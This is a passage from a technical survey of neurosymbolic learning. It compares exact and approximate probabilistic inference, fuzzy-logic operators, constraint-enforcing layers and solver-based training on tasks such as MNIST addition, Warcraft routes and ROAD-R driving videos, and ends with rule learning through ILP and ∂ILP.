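DeepProbLog obtains the gradients from the circuit it has already built. Each node carries the probability and its derivatives, and the usual rules for sums and products combine them on the way up. The chain rule then links the result to a weight θ inside the network:

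dL/dθ = ∂L/∂P · Σᵢ (∂P/∂pᵢ) · (∂pᵢ/∂θ).

The first factor comes from the loss, the second from the circuit, and the third from ordinary backpropagation. Since the same network processes both images, the two corrections to its weights are added together.

An update of this kind makes the network's most probable reading even more probable. If A were really a 2 and B a 3, the example would move the predictions for both in the wrong direction, and other training pairs would have to correct the mistake. Early in training, no reading is much more probable than the others. If the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, all six pairs that sum to 5 are equally likely, so the first update only favours the digits 0 to 5 over 6 to 9.

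### Why exact counting becomes slow

An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding problem in the class #P is to count the solutions, which is harder. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means that a fast method for it would solve every problem in #P quickly. If each of n statements has a probability of 0.5, every truth assignment has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so multiplying the weighted model count by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying assignments. A method that always computed the weighted count quickly could therefore also count solutions quickly. According to Maene and colleagues, even approximating the weighted count with a guaranteed relative error is NP-hard, and so is approximating its gradient with such a guarantee.

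Knowledge compilation does not remove this difficulty. Once a circuit exists, the system can reuse it with new probabilities at every training step, and each evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. But building the circuit may take exponential time, and the circuit may be exponentially large. Compilers split a formula into cases by taking one statement at a time as true or false, and they save space wherever two cases leave the same problem to solve. When the constraints tie many statements together, few cases leave the same problem, and the number of cases can double with each statement.

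A formula can have many solutions and still be easy to handle. Ten hazards can combine in 1,023 ways that lead to "stop", but a circuit needs only ten branches to cover them all. The first branch covers every case where the first hazard is present, the second covers those where the first is absent and the second is present, and so on.

Researchers usually measure the problem by giving the system longer numbers to add. The images of two N-digit numbers have 10²ᴺ possible readings. Van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI* that six pairs of one-digit numbers add up to 13, while 64 pairs of two-digit numbers add up to 135. At 15 digits, a sum can have about 10¹⁵ such pairs. In the paper's measurements, DeepProbLog's prediction time grew about a hundredfold with each additional digit.

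Addition does not have to be this slow. A program can work through the columns from right to left, storing only the probability that it carries a 1. Each column has two possible carries and ten possible digits for the first number, and the label then fixes the second number's digit. That makes 20 products per column, or 300 for 15 digits, and the result is exact. A general-purpose system has to find this structure itself or do without it. Results on long sums therefore show how a method performs when it does not exploit a problem's structure, but they do not show that it can handle problems that have no such structure.

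### Faster methods and what they give up

A simple way to save time is to keep only the k most likely proofs, as the system Scallop can do. With k = 1, Scallop would keep only (3, 2) in the example and treat it as certain. *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (Verreet, De Smet and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can reinforce a network's mistakes. The size of the error also depends on the discarded proofs, so setting k does not guarantee any level of accuracy.

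Another approach is to draw digits at random from the network's probabilities and check how often they give the right sum. The estimate is correct on average, but at the start of training almost every draw fails. For 15-digit numbers, an untrained network would hit the right sum at most about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Maene and colleagues compared sampled gradients with the true gradient while training a network on four-digit addition with exact inference. The sampled gradients barely resembled the true one for about 700 training steps, then became accurate because the network had learned to read most digits.

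De Smet, Sansone and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2023), in *Differentiable Sampling of Categorical Distributions Using the CatLog-Derivative Trick*, reduce the randomness with an estimator called IndeCateR. It takes each image in turn, tries all ten digits for it and samples only the other images. The estimate is still correct on average, and they prove that its variance is no higher than that of REINFORCE, the standard sampling method. However, IndeCateR takes more computation. Adding two four-digit numbers involves eight images with ten possible digits each, so N samples require 80N checks of the sum, though a graphics processor (GPU) can run many of them at once. IndeCateR also requires the concepts to be independent, and it cannot help when no sample satisfies the formula.

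A-NeSI replaces the calculation with a second neural network that approximates it. The training program generates probabilities for the digits, samples digits from them, applies the ordinary addition rule and trains the second network to predict the sum from the probabilities. This needs no images, so the program can generate unlimited examples. The digit reader then learns from gradients that pass through the second network. Van Krieken and colleagues reached 75.9% accuracy on sums of 15-digit numbers. The low figure reflects the length of the task rather than poor digit reading. Each sum requires reading 30 images without an error, so a reader that recognises 99% of digits would get 74.0% of sums right. Prediction time grew roughly linearly with the number of digits.

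A-NeSI's results are approximate, with no bound on the error. When the second network predicted the 15-digit sums itself, accuracy fell to 54.7%, so it had not fully learned to add. A-NeSI also depends on a good choice of made-up probabilities. When the second network received only the digit reader's own outputs, accuracy on 15 digits was close to zero. On a harder task, finding the lowest-cost route across a 30-by-30 map from the game Warcraft, A-NeSI by itself found the right route in 17% of cases. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) calls the need for these prior probabilities a significant limitation and recommends tests on more common counting problems.

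EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN (EXAL) samples only combinations that give the right answer. A randomised solver first finds some explanations of the label, such as (3, 2) and (2, 3) for a sum of 5. EXAL then weights each explanation by the probability the network gives it and trains the network on the weighted explanations. If the solver has found only (3, 2), the estimate of P(sum = 5) is 0.56, which is too low. The estimate becomes exact once the solver has found every explanation. Verreet and colleagues prove bounds on the error and show that a more varied sample tightens them.

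Their times for training on the same hardware, with A-NeSI as the comparison, were as follows:

| Digits per number | EXAL: accuracy | EXAL: minutes | A-NeSI: accuracy | A-NeSI: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.8% | 51 | 96.0% | 82 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 75 | 92.6% | 198 |
| 15 | 73.3% | 199 | 75.9% | 1,980 |

EXAL was ten times as fast at 15 digits but slightly less accurate. It also found 81% of the routes on the large Warcraft map. Both tasks suit the method because explanations are easy to find. In the digit task, for example, any first number that is not too large or too small can be paired with a valid second number. In general, finding an explanation is NP-hard. Verreet and colleagues add that EXAL will do badly when there are many explanations and only one of them is useful for training.

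### Search with guaranteed bounds

The methods above either compute the full probability or accept an error of unknown or loosely bounded size. Marra and colleagues describe a third option, anytime counting, from 2024 work by Dubray, Schaus and Nijssen. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the count, narrows the gap between them step by step, and can stop whenever time runs out. *DPNL* (Valentin, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to train neural networks.

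DPNL fixes one concept at a time instead of collecting all the proofs in advance. It uses a program, the oracle, to check whether the concepts fixed so far already guarantee the label or rule it out. If so, DPNL can stop exploring that branch. For long sums, the oracle runs column addition on the digits available, so it can reject a pair of numbers as soon as the last digit of their sum is wrong.

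In the two-image example, the bounds start at 0 and 1. DPNL might first try A = 3. With B = 2 the sum is right, which raises the lower bound to 0.56. With B = 3 the sum is wrong, which lowers the upper bound by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to 0.76. If the search stops here, the midpoint of 0.66 is off by at most 0.10. Trying A = 2 as well brings both bounds to 0.62.

Valentin and colleagues compared several systems on MNIST addition. The table gives their accuracy and, in brackets, the seconds of reasoning per training example:

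| System | 2 digits | 3 digits | 4 digits | 8 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPNL, exact | 91.0% (0.03) | 87.4% (0.48) | 83.2% (6.13) | Timed out |
| DPNL, stopped by a time limit | 91.2% (0.006) | 86.4% (0.03) | 82.7% (0.27) | 72.3% (1.94) |
| DeepProbLog | 91.0% (0.48) | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| Scallop, likeliest proofs only | 82.6% (0.02) | 75.2% (0.95) | Timed out | Timed out |
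| A-NeSI, with explanations | 89.5% (0.02) | 77.1% (0.02) | 65.8% (0.03) | 70.2% (0.03) |

Exact DPNL can handle two more digits than DeepProbLog, but the time it takes still grows 13- to 16-fold with each digit. Stopping early reduces accuracy very little up to four digits. At eight digits, the results had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points between runs, compared with three for A-NeSI.

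Valentin and colleagues gave all the systems a similar, short training schedule. A-NeSI trained for much longer in its own paper, where it reached 92.6% on four digits. Training time also explains why A-NeSI does better in the table on eight digits than on four, since every system trained longer on the eight-digit task. The table is a fair comparison of what the systems learn in a short time, but not of how good they can get.

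A guaranteed bound also doesn't ensure that the network learns. DPNL was trained to tell valid 4-by-4 Sudoku grids of handwritten digits from invalid ones. With a time limit of 0.06 seconds per grid it scored 53%, barely better than guessing, and with 0.08 seconds it scored 88%. If the limit is too short, the bounds are too loose to train the network, and an engineer has to find a long enough limit by trial. On 9-by-9 grids, which have 10⁸¹ possible fillings, the early-stopping version reached 75.7% and A-NeSI 72.3%, both with a digit reader trained beforehand.

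Valentin and colleagues also tested the systems on identifying plant species from leaf images, a task with only 120 combinations of concepts. Exact DPNL scored 80.8% and DeepProbLog 43.3%. Both compute the same probability, so the gap must come from how the experimenters set up or trained the systems rather than from inference.

### Faster circuits and harder formulas

*KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) keeps exact counting but evaluates the circuit faster. Most systems compute a circuit one node at a time, often on an ordinary processor, because its irregular connections make it hard to run efficiently on a GPU. KLay sorts the nodes into layers that each depend only on the one before, so a GPU can compute a whole layer at once. It also merges identical parts, for example among the circuits for the 19 possible sums of two digits. The reported speed-ups reach several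 orders of magnitude. But a compiler still has to produce the circuit first, so KLay helps only with formulas that have a circuit of manageable size.

Most of these comparisons use addition and a few puzzles. In their study of hardness, Maene and colleagues used more demanding formulas from an annual competition for model-counting programs. They compared the direction of each method's gradient with that of the true gradient, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Sampling from the network's probabilities scored between 0.00 and 0.04, even with 10,000 samples. Their own method, WeightME, scored between 0.72 and 0.82. It samples satisfying assignments in proportion to their probability, which requires repeated calls to a solver. In the addition example, it would draw (3, 2) about 90% of the time.

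They then tried to train on 33 of the easier formulas, all with fewer than 1,000 variables. None of the fast approximations they tested succeeded consistently, although exact solvers handle these formulas well. An approximation that works on long sums may therefore fail on a formula of moderate size, so it is worth checking whether exact counting is feasible before using one.

### Must the concepts be independent?

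All the calculations so far multiply the probabilities of separate concepts. This assumes that, for a given input x, the concepts are independent:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × …

The independence assumption limits what a network can express. Suppose the images are blurred and the label 5 leaves (2, 3) and (3, 2) equally plausible. Each pair should then get a probability of 0.5. But if the digits are independent, a network that gives 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each for both images also gives 0.25 each to (2, 2) and (3, 3), which the label rules out, so P(sum = 5) is only 0.5. The network can raise it to 1 only by giving one of the two correct pairs a probability of 1. Training pushes it to do so even if nothing in the data supports that choice. If the choice is wrong, the network has learned what Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of concepts that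 still gives the right answer.

Van Krieken, Minervini, Ponti and Vergari pressed the objection in a 2025 paper on reasoning shortcuts under the independence assumption. Marra and colleagues reply that the results hold for models that impose independence, but that this is a choice made in particular models, not a general feature of neural-symbolic AI. Several systems represent dependencies between concepts directly, and DeepProbLog can represent them through rules that give two concepts a common cause. Suppose that in the burglar alarm program, whose facts are all independent, John also calls if he hears the alarm. The two calls then depend on each other. Mary calls with probability 0.14, but this rises to 0.5 given that John has called, because the alarm must be ringing.

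The reply is correct about what the languages can express, but the objection still applies to most of the results above. DPNL, A-NeSI, IndeCateR and the standard two-line program for MNIST addition all assume independent concepts. A network that reads eight images independently needs 80 probabilities. Without the independence assumption, a complete table of joint probabilities would have 100 million entries, so practical systems need something more compact, such as a model of pairwise dependencies or the diffusion process that van Krieken and others proposed in 2025. A joint model can then keep (2, 3) and (3, 2) equally likely until further data or labels provide evidence for one of them.

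## Joining a network to logic by fuzzy truth values, constraints and solver calls

Probabilistic methods take a lot of computation because they add up all the ways in which a formula can be true. Fuzzy logic avoids this by replacing each "and" and "or" with a simple calculation on numbers between 0 and 1, so the computation grows only with the length of the formula. But the result is not a probability, and it depends on which calculation the engineer chooses.

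### Partly true statements

In fuzzy logic, 0 means completely false, 1 means completely true, and a statement such as "this person is tall" can lie anywhere in between. Neural-symbolic systems use the network's outputs as truth values. If the network gives a probability of 0.8 that image A shows a 3, the statement "A = 3" is true to degree 0.8. Three sets of operators are common:

| Logic | a and b | a or b |
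|---|---|---|
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b |
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 |

In all three, "not a" is 1 − a.

In the previous section's example, image A is a 2 (0.2) or a 3 (0.8), image B is a 2 (0.7) or a 3 (0.3), and the label 5 gives the rule "(A = 2 and B = 3) or (A = 3 and B = 2)".

| Method | A = 2 and B = 3 | A = 3 and B = 2 | Whole rule |
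|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.586 |
| Gödel | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Product logic comes closest to the probability. Its value is too low because its "or" subtracts 0.06 × 0.56 for the case where both pairs are correct, which cannot happen.

The operators also decide what the network learns. The next table shows how fast the truth of the rule rises with each input:

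| Method | A = 2 | A = 3 | B = 2 | B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Gödel | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Gödel logic sends a gradient only to "B = 2", the weaker half of the stronger pair. Łukasiewicz logic sends equal gradients to both halves of that pair and none to the other pair. At the start of training, if every digit has a probability of 0.1, each Łukasiewicz "and" comes to 0 and stays there under small changes, so the network receives no gradient.

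*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) showed that these problems are general. Any formula built only from Gödel operators passes a nonzero gradient to at most one input. When Łukasiewicz logic combines n truth values into a "for all", only 1/n! of possible inputs produce a nonzero gradient, which is less than 1% when n is 5.

Fuzzy "if … then" rules can also lead training to make the wrong correction. In product logic, "if it is a raven, it is black" has the truth value 1 − a + a × c, where a is the truth value of "raven" and c that of "black". If a network gives an object 0.6 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black", training can increase the rule's truth value by raising "black" (at a rate of 0.6 per unit change) or by lowering "raven" (at a rate of 0.7). Lowering "raven" is usually the better correction, because most things that aren't black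 aren't ravens. With a common Gödel version of "if … then", training never lowers "raven", and it raises "black" even for an object that is almost certainly neither.

In their experiments, van Krieken and colleagues got the largest improvement by mixing operators from different families, although the mixture breaks some of the usual laws of logic. Even a single family breaks some of them. For example, "R or P" and "R or (not R and P)" are equivalent in ordinary logic. If R (a red light) has a truth value of 0.9 and P (a pedestrian) has 0.2, product logic gives 0.92 for the first formula and 0.902 for the second, so the score depends on how an engineer writes the rule.

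### Logic Tensor Networks

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) apply fuzzy logic to rules about objects and relations. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, represent every object as an array of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. A predicate such as "shows a 3" is a function, usually a neural network, that turns the array into a truth value. They use product logic for "and", "or" and "if … then", with tiny adjustments that keep gradients from vanishing or exploding. For "for all" and "there is", they use averages:

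for all: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)ᵖ )^(1/p)

there is: ( (1/n) Σ aᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the truth values for the n objects, and raising p makes the average stricter by giving low values more weight. Suppose a rule holds to degree 0.9 for two images and 0.3 for a third. With p = 1, "for all" gives the ordinary mean, 0.70. With p = 2 it gives 0.59, and as p grows it approaches the minimum, 0.3.

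The engineer writes labels as rules too, such as "every image in this set shows a 3". The system computes the truth value of each rule on a batch of data and combines these values into one number, the satisfaction. The loss is 1 minus the satisfaction, and backpropagation adjusts the networks to reduce it. The engineer can then query the truth values of formulas that were not among the rules. After training on 200 crabs with the rule that no crab is both blue and orange, the truth value of "blue crabs are not orange" had risen, and that of "every blue crab is male" had fallen.

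For MNIST addition with the label 5, the rule is that there is a pair of digits adding up to 5 such that the first image shows the first digit and the second image shows the second. Six pairs qualify. With p = 1, "there is" averages their truth values, which gives 0.62 / 6 ≈ 0.10 in the example. This is the probability from the previous section divided by a constant, which is why training with p = 1 works. But it is a poor truth value, because even a network that reads both digits perfectly would score only 1/6, since only one of the six pairs can be right.

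A higher p comes closer to the meaning of "there is", but favours whichever pair looks best early on. Badreddine and colleagues got poor results with p = 2 from the start and good ones by raising p gradually from 1 to 6. They report accuracy similar to DeepProbLog's, with running times of the same order as a plain network's. But training got stuck in about one run in five. They averaged the best 10 of 15 runs, so the comparison with DeepProbLog's published figures favours their method.

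Fuzzy logic also does not eliminate all combinatorial computation. The rule for adding two two-digit numbers involves four digits, which gives 10,000 combinations before the program discards those with the wrong sum.

A later software library, *LTNtorch* (2024), offers all three sets of operators, and *logLTN* (2023) calculates in logarithms. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* also favours logarithms for "for all". Summing the logarithms of the truth values gives each example a gradient of 1/aᵢ, where aᵢ is its truth value, so the examples that violate a rule most get the strongest correction.

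### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

LTN and the semantic loss only encourage a network to follow rules. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes a range of assurances. Networks trained without any requirements are at one end and need outside checks. Methods that use requirements as constraints during learning are in the middle, and networks with the requirements built into their architecture are at the other end.

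CCN+ (Coherent-by-Construction Network+) belongs at the strict end. It is an output layer that corrects a network's predictions so that they always satisfy a set of propositional constraints. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* describes two phases:

1. **Compile.** An engineer puts the outputs in order. The compiler turns each constraint into a rule whose conclusion concerns the last output it mentions, and works out a set of rules for each output.
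2. **Apply.** The layer goes through the outputs in order and adjusts each one until it satisfies its rules.

Under the traffic rule S ⇔ (R ∨ P), a car must stop (S) exactly when there is a red light (R) or a pedestrian (P). If a network outputs 0.9 for R, 0.2 for P and 0.3 for S, and anything above 0.5 counts as true, then it detects the red light but does not predict "stop", which breaks the rule.

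With the order R, P, S, the layer does not change R or P. Under Gödel operators, the rule "if R or P, then S" requires S to be at least 0.9, the larger of 0.9 and 0.2. The rule "if neither, then not S" limits S to at most 0.9. The layer therefore raises S from 0.3 to 0.9, and the car stops.

If S comes first, the layer keeps its value of 0.3. The rule "if not S, then not R" then lowers R from 0.9 to 0.3, and P also ends up at 0.3. All three outputs are false, which satisfies the constraint, and the car runs the red light. An enforcing layer guarantees that the outputs are consistent, but the order determines which values it keeps and which it changes to fit them. Here the engineer should put perception before action.

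Because the layer is differentiable, it can also be used during training. *PiShield* (2024) provides such "Shield Layers" as a software package and guarantees that the requirements hold for any input. Semantic probabilistic layers instead enforce constraints with a compiled circuit, which can become very large.

**Shielding** applies the same idea to an agent's actions, blocking or replacing any that break a formal specification. A shield can also work during training, when trial and error would otherwise lead the agent to try dangerous actions. Marra and colleagues point out that looking further ahead can require much more computation. But a driving shield has to look ahead, because if it checks only the next instant, it will block "drive on" only at the stop line, when the car can no longer brake in time.

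### Penalties and corrections on driving videos

ROAD-R, a data set of real traffic scenes, allows a direct comparison between encouraging a network to satisfy constraints and enforcing them. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (*ROAD-R*, 2022) started from 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators had drawn a box around every road user and traffic light, and used a set of 41 labels to describe what it is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 constraints by hand. Most rule out pairs of labels, such as a light being both red and green. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives the example that a traffic light cannot turn left. The constraints allow about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

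The researchers kept only constraints that every annotation in the data set satisfied. They dropped the constraint that nothing moves towards and away from the car at once, because some mistaken annotations violated it. The remaining constraints therefore never conflicted with the labels used for scoring, which is unusual.

Six video networks trained without the constraints broke at least one of them in more than 90% of predictions. Many of these violations may have been missing labels rather than contradictions. Every box must contain something and nearly everything must have a location, so a prediction with no labels breaks two constraints, and most of the predictions broke about two. However, all six networks sometimes labelled a light as both red and green.

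To encourage compliance, Giunchiglia and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

α × Σ (1 − truth of constraint i), summed over all 243 constraints.

They tried all three fuzzy logics and values of 1, 10 and 100 for the weight α. To enforce the constraints, they passed each finished prediction to a MaxSAT solver, which treats the constraints as hard conditions that must all hold and the network's labels as soft conditions, keeping labels with the greatest possible total weight. Finding the correction that gives up the least weight is NP-hard in general, but here the solver took about a millisecond.

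The score in the table is mean average precision for boxes that overlap the true box by at least half, where 100 is perfect. The six-network averages come from the published results for each network:

| Method | Average of six networks | Best network | Breaks constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 29.57 | 30.78 | In over 90% of predictions |
| Penalty (Łukasiewicz) | 30.25 | 31.78 | About as often |
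| Correction with the fewest changes | 29.30 | 30.56 | Never |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 29.64 | 30.78 | Never |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 30.35 | 31.81 | Never |

The penalty improved the scores but did not noticeably reduce violations, while the solver removed every violation but barely improved the scores. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, the scores fell, because this rule does not distinguish reliable labels from unreliable ones. The weighted version protects labels that the network usually gets right and is confident about. Combining the penalty and the solver worked best because they help with different things.

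The gains are small, and the researchers chose the best of several settings for each method, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are. At a stricter overlap threshold of 75%, the product penalty ranked best overall instead of the Łukasiewicz penalty.

The form of the constraints may explain why Łukasiewicz logic did well despite the criticism above. If r and g are the network's outputs for a red and a green light, the Łukasiewicz penalty is r + g − 1, or 0 if that is negative, so it acts only when the two outputs sum to more than 1. The product penalty, r × g, keeps pushing both outputs down even when one is already low. And because the loss adds up the penalties, it never uses the Łukasiewicz "for all", whose gradient vanishes easily.

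### Training with a reasoner that has no gradient

In ROAD-R, the solver runs after training. Using a solver during training is harder. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) describes a network whose predictions are converted to definite digits, which a solver then adds. The solver's answer, like a truth value in ordinary logic, provides no gradient. Marra and colleagues nevertheless call it a misconception that the symbolic part must be differentiable. Only the network needs a gradient, and there are several ways to supply one.

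Abductive learning corrects the concepts a network predicts and trains the network on the corrections. In the running example, the network's most likely reading is (3, 2). If the label were 6 instead of 5, that reading would contradict it. Logical reasoning would then revise the reading to (3, 3), the only pair of 2s and 3s that fits the label. The network would train on this pair as if a person had labelled the digits. The reasoning is deterministic, and the network's probabilities only help decide which outputs to revise.

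EM-NeSy keeps the probabilities. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, adapt expectation maximisation, a classic method for learning with hidden variables, which here are the digits. With the label 5, a full training step goes as follows:

1. The network reads both images and gives its usual probabilities.
2. A reasoner returns the posteriors of the pairs that fit the label, 0.097 for (2, 3) and 0.903 for (3, 2).
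3. The posteriors become fixed training labels. The loss is −0.097 ln 0.06 − 0.903 ln 0.56 = 0.80.
4. Backpropagation runs through the network only. It gives the same raw-score gradients as before: −0.103 for "A = 3", −0.203 for "B = 2" and the opposite values for the other two.
5. Suppose the update changes the raw scores by exactly these amounts. The probability of "A = 3" rises from 0.80 to 0.83 and that of "B = 2" from 0.70 to 0.78. The probability of a sum of 5 rises from 0.62 to 0.68.

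Nothing passes back through the reasoner in step 2, so it can be any program that returns the posteriors, exactly or approximately.

An exact reasoner leaves the gradient unchanged, so the gain is in speed and memory. For long sums, Seibt and colleagues used belief propagation, which is exact for addition and passes probabilities from column to column, much like the carrying method described above. Training on 100-digit numbers took 8.5 minutes, against 36 for backpropagation through the same calculation, and peak memory fell from 91 to 36 gigabytes. Accuracy was 9.2% with belief propagation and 11.6% with backpropagation, and varied widely between runs. As with 15-digit sums, these figures are low because the task is long. Each sum has 200 images, so a network that reads each digit correctly 99% of the time would get only 13% of the sums right.

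The results depend on the quality of the posteriors. When the reasoner returned only the single most likely reading, accuracy on four-digit sums fell from 92.5% to 33.4% and varied widely between runs. Treating a first guess as certain can lock in mistakes, a risk that abductive learning shares. Belief propagation is only approximate for Sudoku, and it failed completely on 9-by-9 grids.

A third approach obtains a substitute gradient by calling the solver again with altered inputs. Suppose a network estimates the time needed to cross each part of a map, and a solver picks the fastest route. The network's estimates add up to 3 hours for the northern route and 4 for the southern one, so the solver picks north, but the correct answer is south. Black-box differentiation shifts the estimates in the direction suggested by the error, for example by adding 2 hours to the northern route and subtracting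 2 from the southern one. The totals are now 5 and 2, so the solver picks south. The difference between its two answers serves as the gradient, and training on it raises the northern estimate and lowers the southern one. If the shift were only 0.1 hours, the solver would still pick north, and the network would learn nothing from this example. An engineer therefore has to choose the size of the shift carefully.

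Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE) also compares solver answers, but adds random perturbations to the scores to estimate the learning signal. Seibt and colleagues tested it on the Warcraft maps. In the version of EM-NeSy shown here, the reasoner samples routes and weights them by the share of the constraints they satisfy:

| Method | 12 × 12 maps | Minutes | 30 × 30 maps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
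| I-MLE | 95.3% | 27 | 93.4% | 228 |
| EM-NeSy, sampled | 98.8% | 7 | 69.6% | 8 |
| A-NeSI | 99.0% | 439 | 67.6% | 1,597 |

EM-NeSy is by far the fastest, but on the large maps both its results and A-NeSI's had a standard deviation of more than 35 percentage points between runs, compared with less than one point for I-MLE. The averages for EM-NeSy and A-NeSI are therefore poor predictors of a single training run. I-MLE also had an advantage on this task because a fast solver exists for shortest paths. Seibt and colleagues did not run it on Sudoku, where the solver calls would have required too much computation.

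### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends first on whether an occasional violation is acceptable. A penalty during training suits a rule that is only usually true, such as that papers cite others on the same topic, because enforcing it would make some correct answers impossible. The penalty also adds no computation after training. If a violation would be dangerous or make the output useless, the system needs an enforcing layer, a solver or a shield when it runs, however well it was trained.

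The choice of method also depends on the size and shape of the rule set. Exact probabilities are the safest choice when the rules compile into a circuit of manageable size. Large stores of facts usually do not, and fuzzy logic has been more common for them. In the survey by Manhaeve and colleagues, six of the eight fuzzy systems that reason through proofs had results on knowledge base completion, compared with two of the nine probabilistic ones. For routes, schedules and similar problems that already have a fast solver, training through solver calls avoids rewriting the problem as logic.

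How the scores will be used also matters. A carmaker that wants a car to brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian exceeds 1% needs a well-calibrated probability. A fuzzy truth value of 0.01 doesn't mean a 1% chance, and it can change if an engineer rewrites the rule or picks another operator. Fuzzy values are adequate for ranking answers or guiding training, as long as nobody reads them as probabilities.

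A system can also use different methods in training and in use. Marra and colleagues note that an approximate signal that takes little compute may be enough for learning, while certifying an output may take much more. An engineer with limited compute can therefore train with a penalty or a few samples and save exact reasoning for the outputs that people will act on.

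## Learning the rules as well as the perception

In most of the tests described so far, an engineer wrote the rules and the network only had to learn what the symbols look like. Learning the rules too is harder, partly because rules are discrete. A weight can move from 0.50 to 0.51, but no rule lies halfway between "X is a parent of Y" and "Y is a parent of X", so gradient descent has no gradient to follow from one to the other.

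The symbols and the rules also depend on each other. If a system has addition built in, reading a 3 as a 5 produces wrong sums, and training on those errors corrects the digit reader. If the system has to learn the rule too, training can leave the misreading in place and fit the rule to it. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to attach ten names to the ten digits, and each has its own table of sums that fits every training label. Early in training both the reader and the rule are wrong, and a wrong answer does not indicate which to change.

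### Searching for a rule

Inductive logic programming (ILP) learns only the rules and takes the symbols as given. The learner receives background facts, positive examples and negative examples. It looks for rules that, together with the facts, entail every positive example and no negative one.

Suppose the facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cara's parent. The learner has to define "grandparent", given that Ann is Cara's grandparent but not Bob's.

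| Candidate: X is a grandparent of Y if … | Ann and Cara (should hold) | Ann and Bob (should not hold) |
|---|---|---|
| X is a parent of Y | No | Yes |
| X is a parent of someone | Yes | Yes |
| X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y | Yes | No |

Only the last candidate fits, and it applies to any family. Without the negative example, the learner could have accepted the second candidate, which makes every parent a grandparent of everyone.

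With three variables and one relation, there are nine possible conditions and 36 ways to choose two of them. With ten relations, there are 90 conditions and 4,005 pairs, and a program made of two such rules has about eight million forms. ILP systems avoid testing them all by using the fact that adding a condition to a rule can only keep its coverage the same or reduce it. If a rule misses a positive example, they can skip every rule made by adding conditions to it. If it covers a negative example, they can skip every rule made by removing conditions from it.

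The definition requires a perfect fit, so one mislabelled example can exclude the correct rule, and the input has to consist of symbols. Some systems therefore add a neural network. In *A Survey of Neurosymbolic Answer Set Programming*, Rader and Russo (2025) describe MetaAbd, which extends abductive learning by searching for the rules while it trains the network. These rules can be recursive and can define their own helper relations. The survey mainly covers answer set programming, a logic language suited to rules with exceptions. Rader and Russo find that systems in this area perform well, but mostly on simple inputs, and rely on hand-written background knowledge and a heavily restricted search for rules.

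### Learning rules by gradient descent

In 2018 Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette published a way to turn the search into ordinary training, known as ∂ILP. Their system keeps all the candidate rules at once and gives each a weight. It works in four steps:

1. An engineer writes a template, which fixes the form of the rules, such as how many extra variables they may contain. The system generates every rule that fits.
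2. Each candidate gets a raw score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. The system applies all the candidates to the facts and mixes their conclusions according to the weights, so each conclusion has a truth value between 0 and 1. It repeats this a fixed number of times, because some conclusions depend on earlier ones.
4. The loss compares the truth values with the examples, and gradient descent adjusts the scores.

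For example, two of the candidates above, "X is a parent of Y" and the correct rule, might each start with a weight of 0.5. After one round of deduction, the correct rule gives "Ann is Cara's grandparent" a truth value of 0.5, and the wrong rule gives "Ann is Bob's grandparent" the same value. The loss is −ln 0.5 − ln(1 − 0.5) = 1.39, and its gradient is −1 for the correct rule's score and +1 for the wrong rule's. A training step of size 1 moves the scores from 0 and 0 to 1 and −1, which raises the correct rule's weight to 0.88. The two truth values become 0.88 and 0.12.

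This kind of learner can tolerate some wrong labels because its loss sums errors and does not require a perfect fit. If nearly all the weight is on one candidate rule when training ends, a person can read that rule.

But the template already contains part of the answer. A template for "grandparent" has to allow a third variable, and an engineer who knows to include one already knows a good deal about the rule. If the correct program needs a helper relation, the template has to allow that too. A looser template leaves more for the system to learn, but the system must store and apply every candidate rule at every step. A benchmark score for rule learning is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the template and how many candidates it allows. If the engineer adjusted the template until training succeeded, the engineer did some of the search.

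Among the surveyed systems that reason through proofs, Manhaeve and colleagues count six of eight fuzzy systems that can learn rules, but only two of nine probabilistic ones. Their list of individual systems marks three probabilistic ones: αILP, DeepProbLog and NLProlog. They suggest that probabilistic inference takes too much computation for a search over rules to be practical. A system that compiles its rules into a circuit would need a new circuit for each set of rules it tries.

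Other designs drop the readable rule altogether. Neural Logic Machines, for example, learn relations between objects but store them in network weights.

### Growing a library of programs

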